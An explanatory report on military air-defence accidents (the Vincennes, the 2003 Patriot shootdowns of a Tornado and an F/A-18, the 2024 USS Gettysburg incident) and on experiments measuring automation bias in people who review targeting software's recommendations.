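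Cox's account explains how people with an accurate radar could report a descent that never happened. It also fits the reported speed, since the airliner was flying at only about 380 knots. But it fits less well with other parts of the formal investigation. In the investigation's summary, the airliner received the number 4131 within seconds of the Vincennes detecting it, and about a minute before the Sides did. In Cox's account, that number came from the Sides. This is weak evidence against his account, because the investigators called the airliner 4131 throughout and may have applied the number to the period before the change.

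A more serious difficulty is that most of the reports came from the tactical information coordinator, whose own readout, Crist concluded, would have shown a steady climb. Crist based this conclusion on the investigators' reconstruction of the operators' button presses and the information on their consoles. The coordinator, who helped manage the air picture, called out a falling altitude when the aircraft was 11 nautical miles away, possibly again at 10, and again at 9. A mix-up over the number in the captain's question can't explain those reports unless the coordinator was repeating someone else or reading a different display. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently.

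The investigators favoured a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way misread evidence against it. According to *Machine Failing*, later researchers have put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Alternatively, someone may have misread the falling range as a falling altitude. The reassigned number is therefore a plausible contributing cause, but the evidence for the misplaced F-14 label is better, because the investigators described exactly how the equipment could have produced it.

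It is also unclear how much the reports of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted they settled the captain's decision to fire, because the first came only 20 to 30 seconds before it. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". The F-14 label had shaped the crew's thinking for much longer. The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but he saw that it was climbing and giving off no fighter radar signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

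### The system changes mode

A machine's mode determines how it responds to a given input, and what it does without any. Mode confusion means believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another. The American researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it in airline cockpits in the 1990s, after computers had taken over much of the routine flying. They wrote about "automation surprises", moments when an aircraft does something its pilots did not expect and can't immediately explain.

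Two modes can look almost the same to an operator, as they did in an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots could set their descent as an angle or as a speed, using the same knob. "-33" meant 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet per minute in the other. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 900 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at roughly 3,300 and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. French investigators could not determine the cause, but confusion between the modes was among their main explanations.

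In that explanation, the pilots entered a command that was right for a different mode. Sarter and Woods described another problem, in which the automation changes mode by itself. For example, an autopilot may do this when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or flies too fast. The only sign may be a few letters changing on a panel. The pilots' mistake is then failing to act, because they don't know there is anything to correct.

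Such a failure can be especially dangerous when a weapon will fire unless someone stops it. A system can start working that way without anyone touching a control. Suppose an Aegis crew has entered a doctrine statement under which the computer fires automatically at any unidentified track closing on the ship faster than 250 metres per second. The crew is watching an aircraft closing at 240 and waiting for it to answer a radio call. If the aircraft speeds up to 255, the computer may fire without approval, although the crew has changed nothing and the console's overall mode is the same.

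A new classification could have a similar effect. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, US Patriot crews must now use manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, but typically use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars. If the software relabels an aircraft as a radar-homing missile, the battery may then engage it automatically.

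Sometimes the operator changes a setting by accident. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who tested an early Patriot interface, recalls in *Machine Failing* that even an insect landing on it could change the settings.

The cockpit research shows that trained professionals lose track of modes, but we can't use it to estimate how often weapon crews do. Airline pilots use their automation on almost every flight and can often notice unexpected behaviour from their instruments or the aircraft's motion. An air defence crew may go months without a real engagement, and might get no clear sign that the system is in the wrong mode until it launches a weapon.

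### An update changes behaviour behind the same screen

Operators learn from experience when to trust a piece of software, but an update can make that experience misleading without changing the interface. In the earlier example of two weapons and two targets, correcting one stored kill chance made both weapons switch targets. If an engineer loads the corrected table overnight, the morning crew sees a different recommendation for the same attack, and nothing on the screen shows that the table is the reason.

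Changes to a learned model are harder to trace. Retraining adjusts many of the model's internal numbers at once, so an attempt to fix one kind of error can affect unrelated cases. Suppose the old model misidentifies 100 of 1,000 test tracks and the new one misidentifies 70. The new model is better overall, but it may have corrected 60 of the old errors and introduced 30 new ones. If the corrected errors involved small drones and the new ones involve helicopters, an operator used to the old model may keep double-checking small drones and trusting the model on helicopters.

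The scores a model gives its answers can also change when the model is replaced. If the software lists every object that scores above 0.8 as a possible target, a new model that tends to give higher scores might increase the list from 12 objects to 19 with no change on the ground. An operator could easily mistake this for an enemy build-up. If the software uses a model on a remote server, the supplier can replace that model without installing anything on the operator's computer.

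Leaving software unchanged can also be dangerous, because its performance can deteriorate as it runs. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error that made the system's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran without a restart. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. *Machine Failing* argues for frequent revisions based on users' reports, which would deliver such corrections sooner but would also give crews more changes to keep up with.

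A version record would help explain why a recommendation changed. For each recommendation, it would store the time and the versions of the program, model, data tables and settings used. If the software recommended weapon A at 14:05 and weapon B at 14:20, the record might show that a new table of kill probabilities came into use at 14:12. An engineer could then rerun the 14:20 case with the old table to see whether the recommendation went back to A. In the Vincennes investigation, several witnesses reported that the aircraft was descending, and without the ship's tapes investigators would have had much less evidence that it was not.

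But a notice that model 4.2 has replaced model 4.1 doesn't show an operator which targets the software will now treat differently. A useful notice would list where the two versions disagree when run on the same stored cases. In the example above, one model is right and the other wrong in 90 of the 1,000 cases, although the error count fell by only 30. The crew could learn from the notice that most of the new errors involve helicopters. The notice could not cover situations missing from the stored cases, and a crew that received a long notice every week might stop reading them.

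In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted "traceability" as one of its principles for AI. According to Brookings, this means the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including data methods that others can audit. Auditors can spend weeks studying a version record, but a crew starting a shift needs to know within a minute or two which habits from the previous day no longer apply.

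## Why did air defence crews shoot down their own side's aircraft?

US air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and another over the Red Sea in December 2024. Each time, the crew believed they were firing at an enemy missile. Software caused the mistake in 2003, and a mixture of faulty equipment and wrong assumptions caused it in 2024. Investigators found that the crews knew too little about how their equipment could fail, although others in the same forces already knew about some of the faults.

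### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to a base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a missile from a US Patriot battery hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. Its rules also allowed it to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the descending jet matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew's screen therefore showed the symbol for one coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

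It is unclear which mode the battery was in. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot has two. In semi-automatic mode, nothing fires until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The British inquiry describes a crew that decided and then launched, which fits semi-automatic mode better. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating procedure in Iraq was "largely automatic".

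Sources also disagree about how much time the crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time since the symbol appeared and the time left once the crew had checked it. The British figure probably deserves more weight, because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries and Hawley mentions the ten seconds only in passing. The difference matters because a crew with a minute might have been able to ask a neighbouring unit what it could see.

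IFF failed at both ends. The Tornado's ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before the engines started, and it worked. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet answered any queries during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The aircrew had checked their switches and found them correctly set. Without a warning, they had no reason to follow the procedure for flying home with a failed transponder.

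The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The inquiry thought that these limited communications might explain the missing codes, and that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. But loading the codes might have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder.

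Patriot's software counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the Tornado's missing reply helped lead the software to label it as one. When the crew checked for a reply and found none, this seemed to confirm the label. A real anti-radiation missile would not have replied either, so the check could not distinguish a missile from a jet whose transponder wasn't working.

The inquiry also criticised the classification criteria, which were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire a little longer, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The crew would not have needed to work out what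 was wrong with the label, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

The US investigation put more emphasis on the transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF failure, found that the crew had followed the rules, and disciplined nobody. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more convincing because transponders fail from time to time, and a system that mistakes a descending jet for a missile whenever that happens will eventually shoot at a friendly aircraft.

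### The F/A-18

Hawley explains that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers in standby because they wanted a second look before any launch. The software could still track and select targets in automatic mode, but a battery couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18C back to an aircraft carrier, past Karbala in central Iraq. In a last email home, White had named American Patriot missiles as one of the main dangers, according to UPI (2003).

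A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

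Their confidence would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent. If each battery had a 1% chance of reporting a missile that wasn't there, both would do so only once in 10,000 times. But the batteries used the same kind of equipment, so anything that misled one could easily mislead the other. If whatever misled one always misled the other, they would be wrong together once in 100 times.

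Accounts of the launch differ. According to Central Command, the command centre ordered two missiles fired. Hawley writes that the centre's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The two accounts are compatible if Central Command's investigators treated the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire, since it had that effect. Hawley's account is more detailed and draws on the Army's own inquiry, but he published it 14 years later. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers broke standard launch procedures but doesn't specify which ones.

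Accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook White's jet for a missile, but did not explain how. According to Hawley, the track came from electromagnetic interference, and no missile or aircraft was there. The interceptor carried its own radar, which switched on near the end of its flight to find the target and found White's F/A-18, which was nearby. If this is right, even a perfect IFF system on White's jet might not have helped, because the crew were not tracking the jet.

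Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the board knew how the engagement had ended and the director did not. Central Command later announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. With only 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying error rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

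The figure also depends heavily on how many real missiles there were. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2% of engagements.

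The Board thought Patriot was designed for a different kind of war from the one in Iraq. Software that fires with little human checking makes more sense under a heavy missile attack, when most fast objects are hostile and there is little time to respond. In Iraq, nearly everything in the air was friendly. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

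The 11 engagements do not include a third incident, in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery because the aircraft's crew mistook it for an enemy one. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the battery's soldiers had left it running automatically while they took cover, and it had targeted the F-16 as an enemy.

### How crews came to trust the software

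In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that operators had an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led much of the study. The team read documents from the inquiries, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

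Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's original design. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran almost the whole engagement, which was acceptable because a nuclear war would already have begun. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and other objects that are hard to tell apart. When the Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

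In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, despite the Scud that got through at Dhahran. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft during the war, but these were anecdotes and led to no changes.

A series of tests gave firmer warnings by showing that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the people who wrote the training courses heard little about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

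Operators had little preparation for doing so. After 1991 the Army shortened their training and staffed crews with less experienced people. An Army board of inquiry criticised courses built on "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. The drills focused mostly on ballistic missiles, and an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained in 2003 warned that operators' other skills had declined as a result, including keeping track of every aircraft around them.

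Hawley calls the outcome automation bias and argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. The crew may still have a veto, but they have no basis for deciding when to use it.

One objection is that the same training and trust also produced nine successful engagements. A more sceptical crew might have spared the Tornado but let a missile through somewhere else. Hawley's study also doesn't compare crews who fired wrongly with crews who held fire in similar situations, so it can't show how much difference better training would have made. Hawley partly accepts this, writing that specialists can predict what kinds of errors people will make with automation but are very poor at predicting when, or how many.

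But the Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software, which it had written partly in response to the shootdowns, also supports his view. The crews' training had again fallen short, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". This suggests that the two losses in Iraq were not just bad luck.

Hawley warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls a technical specialist on the investigating team saying that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot", but this is his own account of praise for his work, and the Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. There is other evidence that the Army had been warned. In its briefing, the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises, and Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, told Government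 Executive that problems with telling friend from foe had appeared in tests since the early 1990s.

### What changed after 2003

The Air Force first responded to White's death by withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask permission. Hawley thinks that the decision took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

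The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. Weapon Safe separates permission to fire from the launcher's readiness. Standby had the same purpose but tied the two together, so anyone who readied a launcher also gave permission to fire, perhaps without realising it.

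The Army also planned a larger coordination centre for each battalion, because it no longer thought two people in a van could run engagements alone. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong.

Training improved less than Hawley had hoped. His team tested courses built around difficult cases and expert coaching, and got good results. Units bought the new simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. Soldiers also kept moving to other jobs before they became expert. In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's chief tester as saying that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

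Both countries needed to improve IFF. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It called for Mode 4 to be repaired and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. With either measure, the Tornado's crew might have learned that their transponder was not working.

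### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the US aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman was in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group. Like the Vincennes, it had the Aegis combat system.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training first among the factors that led to the shootdown. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had missed the planning for that day's mission.

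On 21 December the carrier's jets took off to strike targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to help defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object.

Several of the crew's sources of information were failing. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had been faulty for weeks. It sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match a reply to the right track. The Gettysburg also had to reduce its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the engagement. A radar plane overhead had radar problems too.

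The people on watch didn't know that the IFF was failing, so they didn't know that a missing reply had become weaker evidence of a missile. As an invented example, suppose that 20 friendly jets and two missiles are approaching a ship. If 98% of friendly jets answer an IFF query, an average of 0.4 jets will be silent, as will both missiles, so a silent track has about a 17% chance of being friendly. If the equipment misses half the replies, ten jets will seem silent and the chance rises to 83%. A crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working will treat a silent track as a probable missile when it is much more likely to be a friendly jet.

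The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, when several F/A-18s were still on their way back. The crew had two of them marked as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. Between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. GMT, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each, according to Marine Corps Times.

The first jet's crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. The second jet's crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

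By then people elsewhere in the group had started to realise the mistake. At 11.25 a military lawyer with the group noticed the markings of friendly aircraft on a track that others had identified as a missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who had the authority to halt the engagement, did not order a halt for almost five minutes.

The delay was a serious failure, but it probably did not cause the first loss. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have prevented the second launch. Most of the five minutes passed after that, when the risk was to a third F/A-18 that the Gettysburg had also targeted but never fired at.

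The investigators held the captain responsible. They concluded that his decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him, but added that he had lost track of the situation and that his team had failed to help him regain it. The Navy removed the captain, Justin Hodges, from command in January 2025. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports the wider findings that watch crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

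The investigators blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone seems to be making a mistake. Captain Carlson of the Sides had failed to do this in 1988, when he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes knew more than he did.

The IFF fault also affected other ships with Aegis. A Navy official told The War Zone that the service had since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies, and another official listed 15 new training measures. It is hard to judge whether these steps will be enough because the Navy redacted many of the investigators' conclusions.

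### Machine, crew and command

| Case | Machine | Crew | Command and developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The software labelled a jet as a missile; the transponder failed without warning | Fired on the label after an IFF check that could not settle the question | Wrote very broad criteria; trained crews to trust the system; sent a battery into action without its communications equipment |
| F/A-18 | The radar or software produced a missile track where there was no missile | Made launchers ready while in automatic mode; did not abort the missile | Used standby as a safety catch without making sure that everyone understood it |
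| Gettysburg | IFF and Link 16 worked intermittently | Took two jets for missiles; did not pass on or question what they knew | Split up the group before the mission; left known faults unrepaired; did not order a halt |

The columns overlap. The Tornado's label was a machine error only because a computer produced it. The software correctly applied criteria that people had chosen. The captain of the Gettysburg belonged to both the crew and the command.

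One way to judge how much a crew's own mistakes mattered is to ask whether another crew with the same training would have acted differently. Another crew would probably also have shot down the Tornado, because the crew that did so followed the rules and their instructors' teaching. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) sets out the timelines of the jet and the battery side by side, and both crews appear to have carried out their required checks. For the F/A-18, a tactical director who remembered the mode would have given a different order, but a procedure that depends on someone remembering a mode in a crisis is a poor one. The Gettysburg's crew had more room to choose differently. The captain himself decided to fire, and the investigators found that people around him had the facts to challenge his decision.

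Commanders were also slow to accept responsibility in 2003, when the official US findings dealt mostly with transponders and crews. The Gettysburg investigation extended further up the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

The United States also lost F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. The losses alone do not establish whether equipment, a crew or a commander was at fault. Early accounts can be incomplete, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release even a summary of its findings on White's death.

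### The missing requirement

To override software, an operator has to notice its choice, understand it well enough to judge it, have time to act and have a command that works. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the choice, because their screen showed a missile coming directly at them. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, they could have overridden the software by not firing. By the British account, they also had time to act. But they did not understand the choice well enough to judge it. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon for an anti-radiation missile did not show the crew that the criteria for that classification were broad, or that the missing IFF reply had already counted towards it.

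In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley's account is right, the tactical director did not notice that the software would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The standby setting prevented a launch until the director cancelled it by accident. The director could still have aborted the missile after launch, but would first have had to realise that something was wrong while two batteries and the command centre were all reporting the same threat.

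The Gettysburg is harder to fit into this scheme, because someone had to override the captain, or correct what he believed, rather than override a computer. Before the first shot, the captain lacked the understanding to stop himself, since he took the jets for missiles. Before the second, the group may have met all the requirements, but through different people. The lawyer had seen the friendly markings and the jets' crews knew who was shooting at them, while the battle watch captain and the admiral could order a halt. The group had at most about a minute to bring that knowledge and authority together, and had hardly trained as one.

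## How often do people catch a wrong recommendation?

Experiments are a better guide than accidents to how often operators accept wrong recommendations, because researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can count how many people follow them. Accident investigations miss the cases in which an operator rejects a wrong recommendation and nothing happens.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as firing at a helicopter that the software has labelled a drone. An omission error is missing something because the software didn't flag it, such as a missile that shows on the radar but not in the list of alerts. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. After three false alarms, for example, a crew may ignore a fourth alert that is real. An operator who rejected everything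 would never make a commission error, so the share of wrong advice people catch means little without the share of good advice they reject.

### The early experiments

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier, Mark Burdick and others. *Automation*, her report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and they had to press a button when, for example, a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

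Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, but general doubt was not enough to make people look at a gauge. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

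A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. This makes some sense, because guarding against omissions requires watching all the gauges continually, not just the one needed to check an instruction.

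Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. Pilots were also prone to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so an operator may sincerely but wrongly report having checked a target.

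The engineer Mary Cummings studied an interface for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's impact and remaining fuel, and another helped the controller choose a new target. In a test of a simple prototype, more automation did not necessarily make controllers perform better, and there were signs of automation bias. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues then had people match missiles to missions with the help of software. Under time pressure, people used the software significantly more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem.

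In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The opinions were wrong about half the time.

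People changed their answer in 23% of these rounds. They did so slightly more often when the picture was harder or when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20% of the time after hearing from the AI. The rate was 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

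That conclusion may be right, but participants who changed an answer were not necessarily making an error. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, which had no time limit. Guessing would have averaged 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

### Tests with military personnel

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier pictures, where people could check the aircraft's features, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the rounds in which it was wrong, compared with about 18% for the public.

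Training is one possible reason for the difference, though Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. They also knew more about AI, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but such adjustments rarely remove every difference between two groups.

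The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when it was described as having undergone "extensive testing" and 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing tests, while the public barely distinguished between the two. In this experiment, both advisers were wrong equally often, so the descriptions didn't help the cadets judge whether to accept the advice. Their response would be sensible if such descriptions were true.

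Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high, because it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice when they were right, received advice that matched their answer and kept that answer. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519 rounds. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it must include nearly all those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

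In an Australian experiment, labels of the kind that AI software might add had no significant effect on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed 81 trainees video clips of a person approaching a fellow soldier. The trainees aimed a simulated gun with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label, some had a wrong one and some had none. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred it for a second group of 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

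The trainees' decisions left room for improvement. In one set of clips, the person produced either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. With clear footage, military clothing and a wrong label, the researchers' model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision for the rifle but only 32% for the camera. Correct labels did not noticeably improve decisions, though a group of 27 is too small to rule out a moderate effect of the labels on blurred footage. Most trainees were confident even in their wrong decisions.

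A much larger study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky adds that the study found no automation bias but has clear limitations.

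This is good evidence that soldiers don't defer to a computer just because it is a computer. It is weaker evidence that they catch a computer's mistakes, because the study compared two sources of advice. Participants who approved 90% of the strikes that officers proposed and 80% of those that software proposed, for example, would be showing algorithm aversion but could still be approving most of the software's errors. It is also unclear whether the extra information helped participants tell good strikes from bad ones. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow.

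Other civilians have deferred to AI far more than the cadets did. The Houston Herald reports that participants in a simulated drone-strike study reversed their own identification of a target about 58% of the time when an AI disagreed. That figure covers only disagreements, whereas the cadets' 8% also includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI had made the same mistake, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

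Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that automation bias exists, and professional pilots made the same kinds of error as Skitka's students. These experiments are less useful for estimating how often a trained crew would make such errors. Volunteers learn the task in a few minutes and have nothing at stake. A crew knows its equipment and the local air traffic, but may also have seen the software be right hundreds of times. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. The Patriot crews who trusted their system too much had far more practice than any volunteer.

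The cadets' test was also easier than a real watch. They gave their own answer before hearing the AI's, they had no other work to do, and the AI was wrong about half the time. An operator on a ship often sees the software's answer first, has a radio to listen to, and may go weeks without seeing an error. These conditions are closer to those Skitka's students faced, so a busy crew would probably catch fewer errors than the cadets did.

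### What review gains and costs

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and that reviewers reject 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones. They stop 30 errors and let 20 through. They also reject about 48 of the 950 sound recommendations, so more than half of their rejections are mistakes.

If the reviewers have to hurry, they may catch only 20% of the errors and reject 2% of the sound recommendations. If the software improves, it might make only 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations. The table combines these possibilities.

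| Case | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors approved | Sound ones rejected | Sound ones rejected per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 50 | 30 | 20 | 48 | 1.6 |
| Hurried review | 50 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Better software, careful review | 10 | 6 | 4 | 50 | 8.3 |
| Better software, hurried review | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 9.9 |

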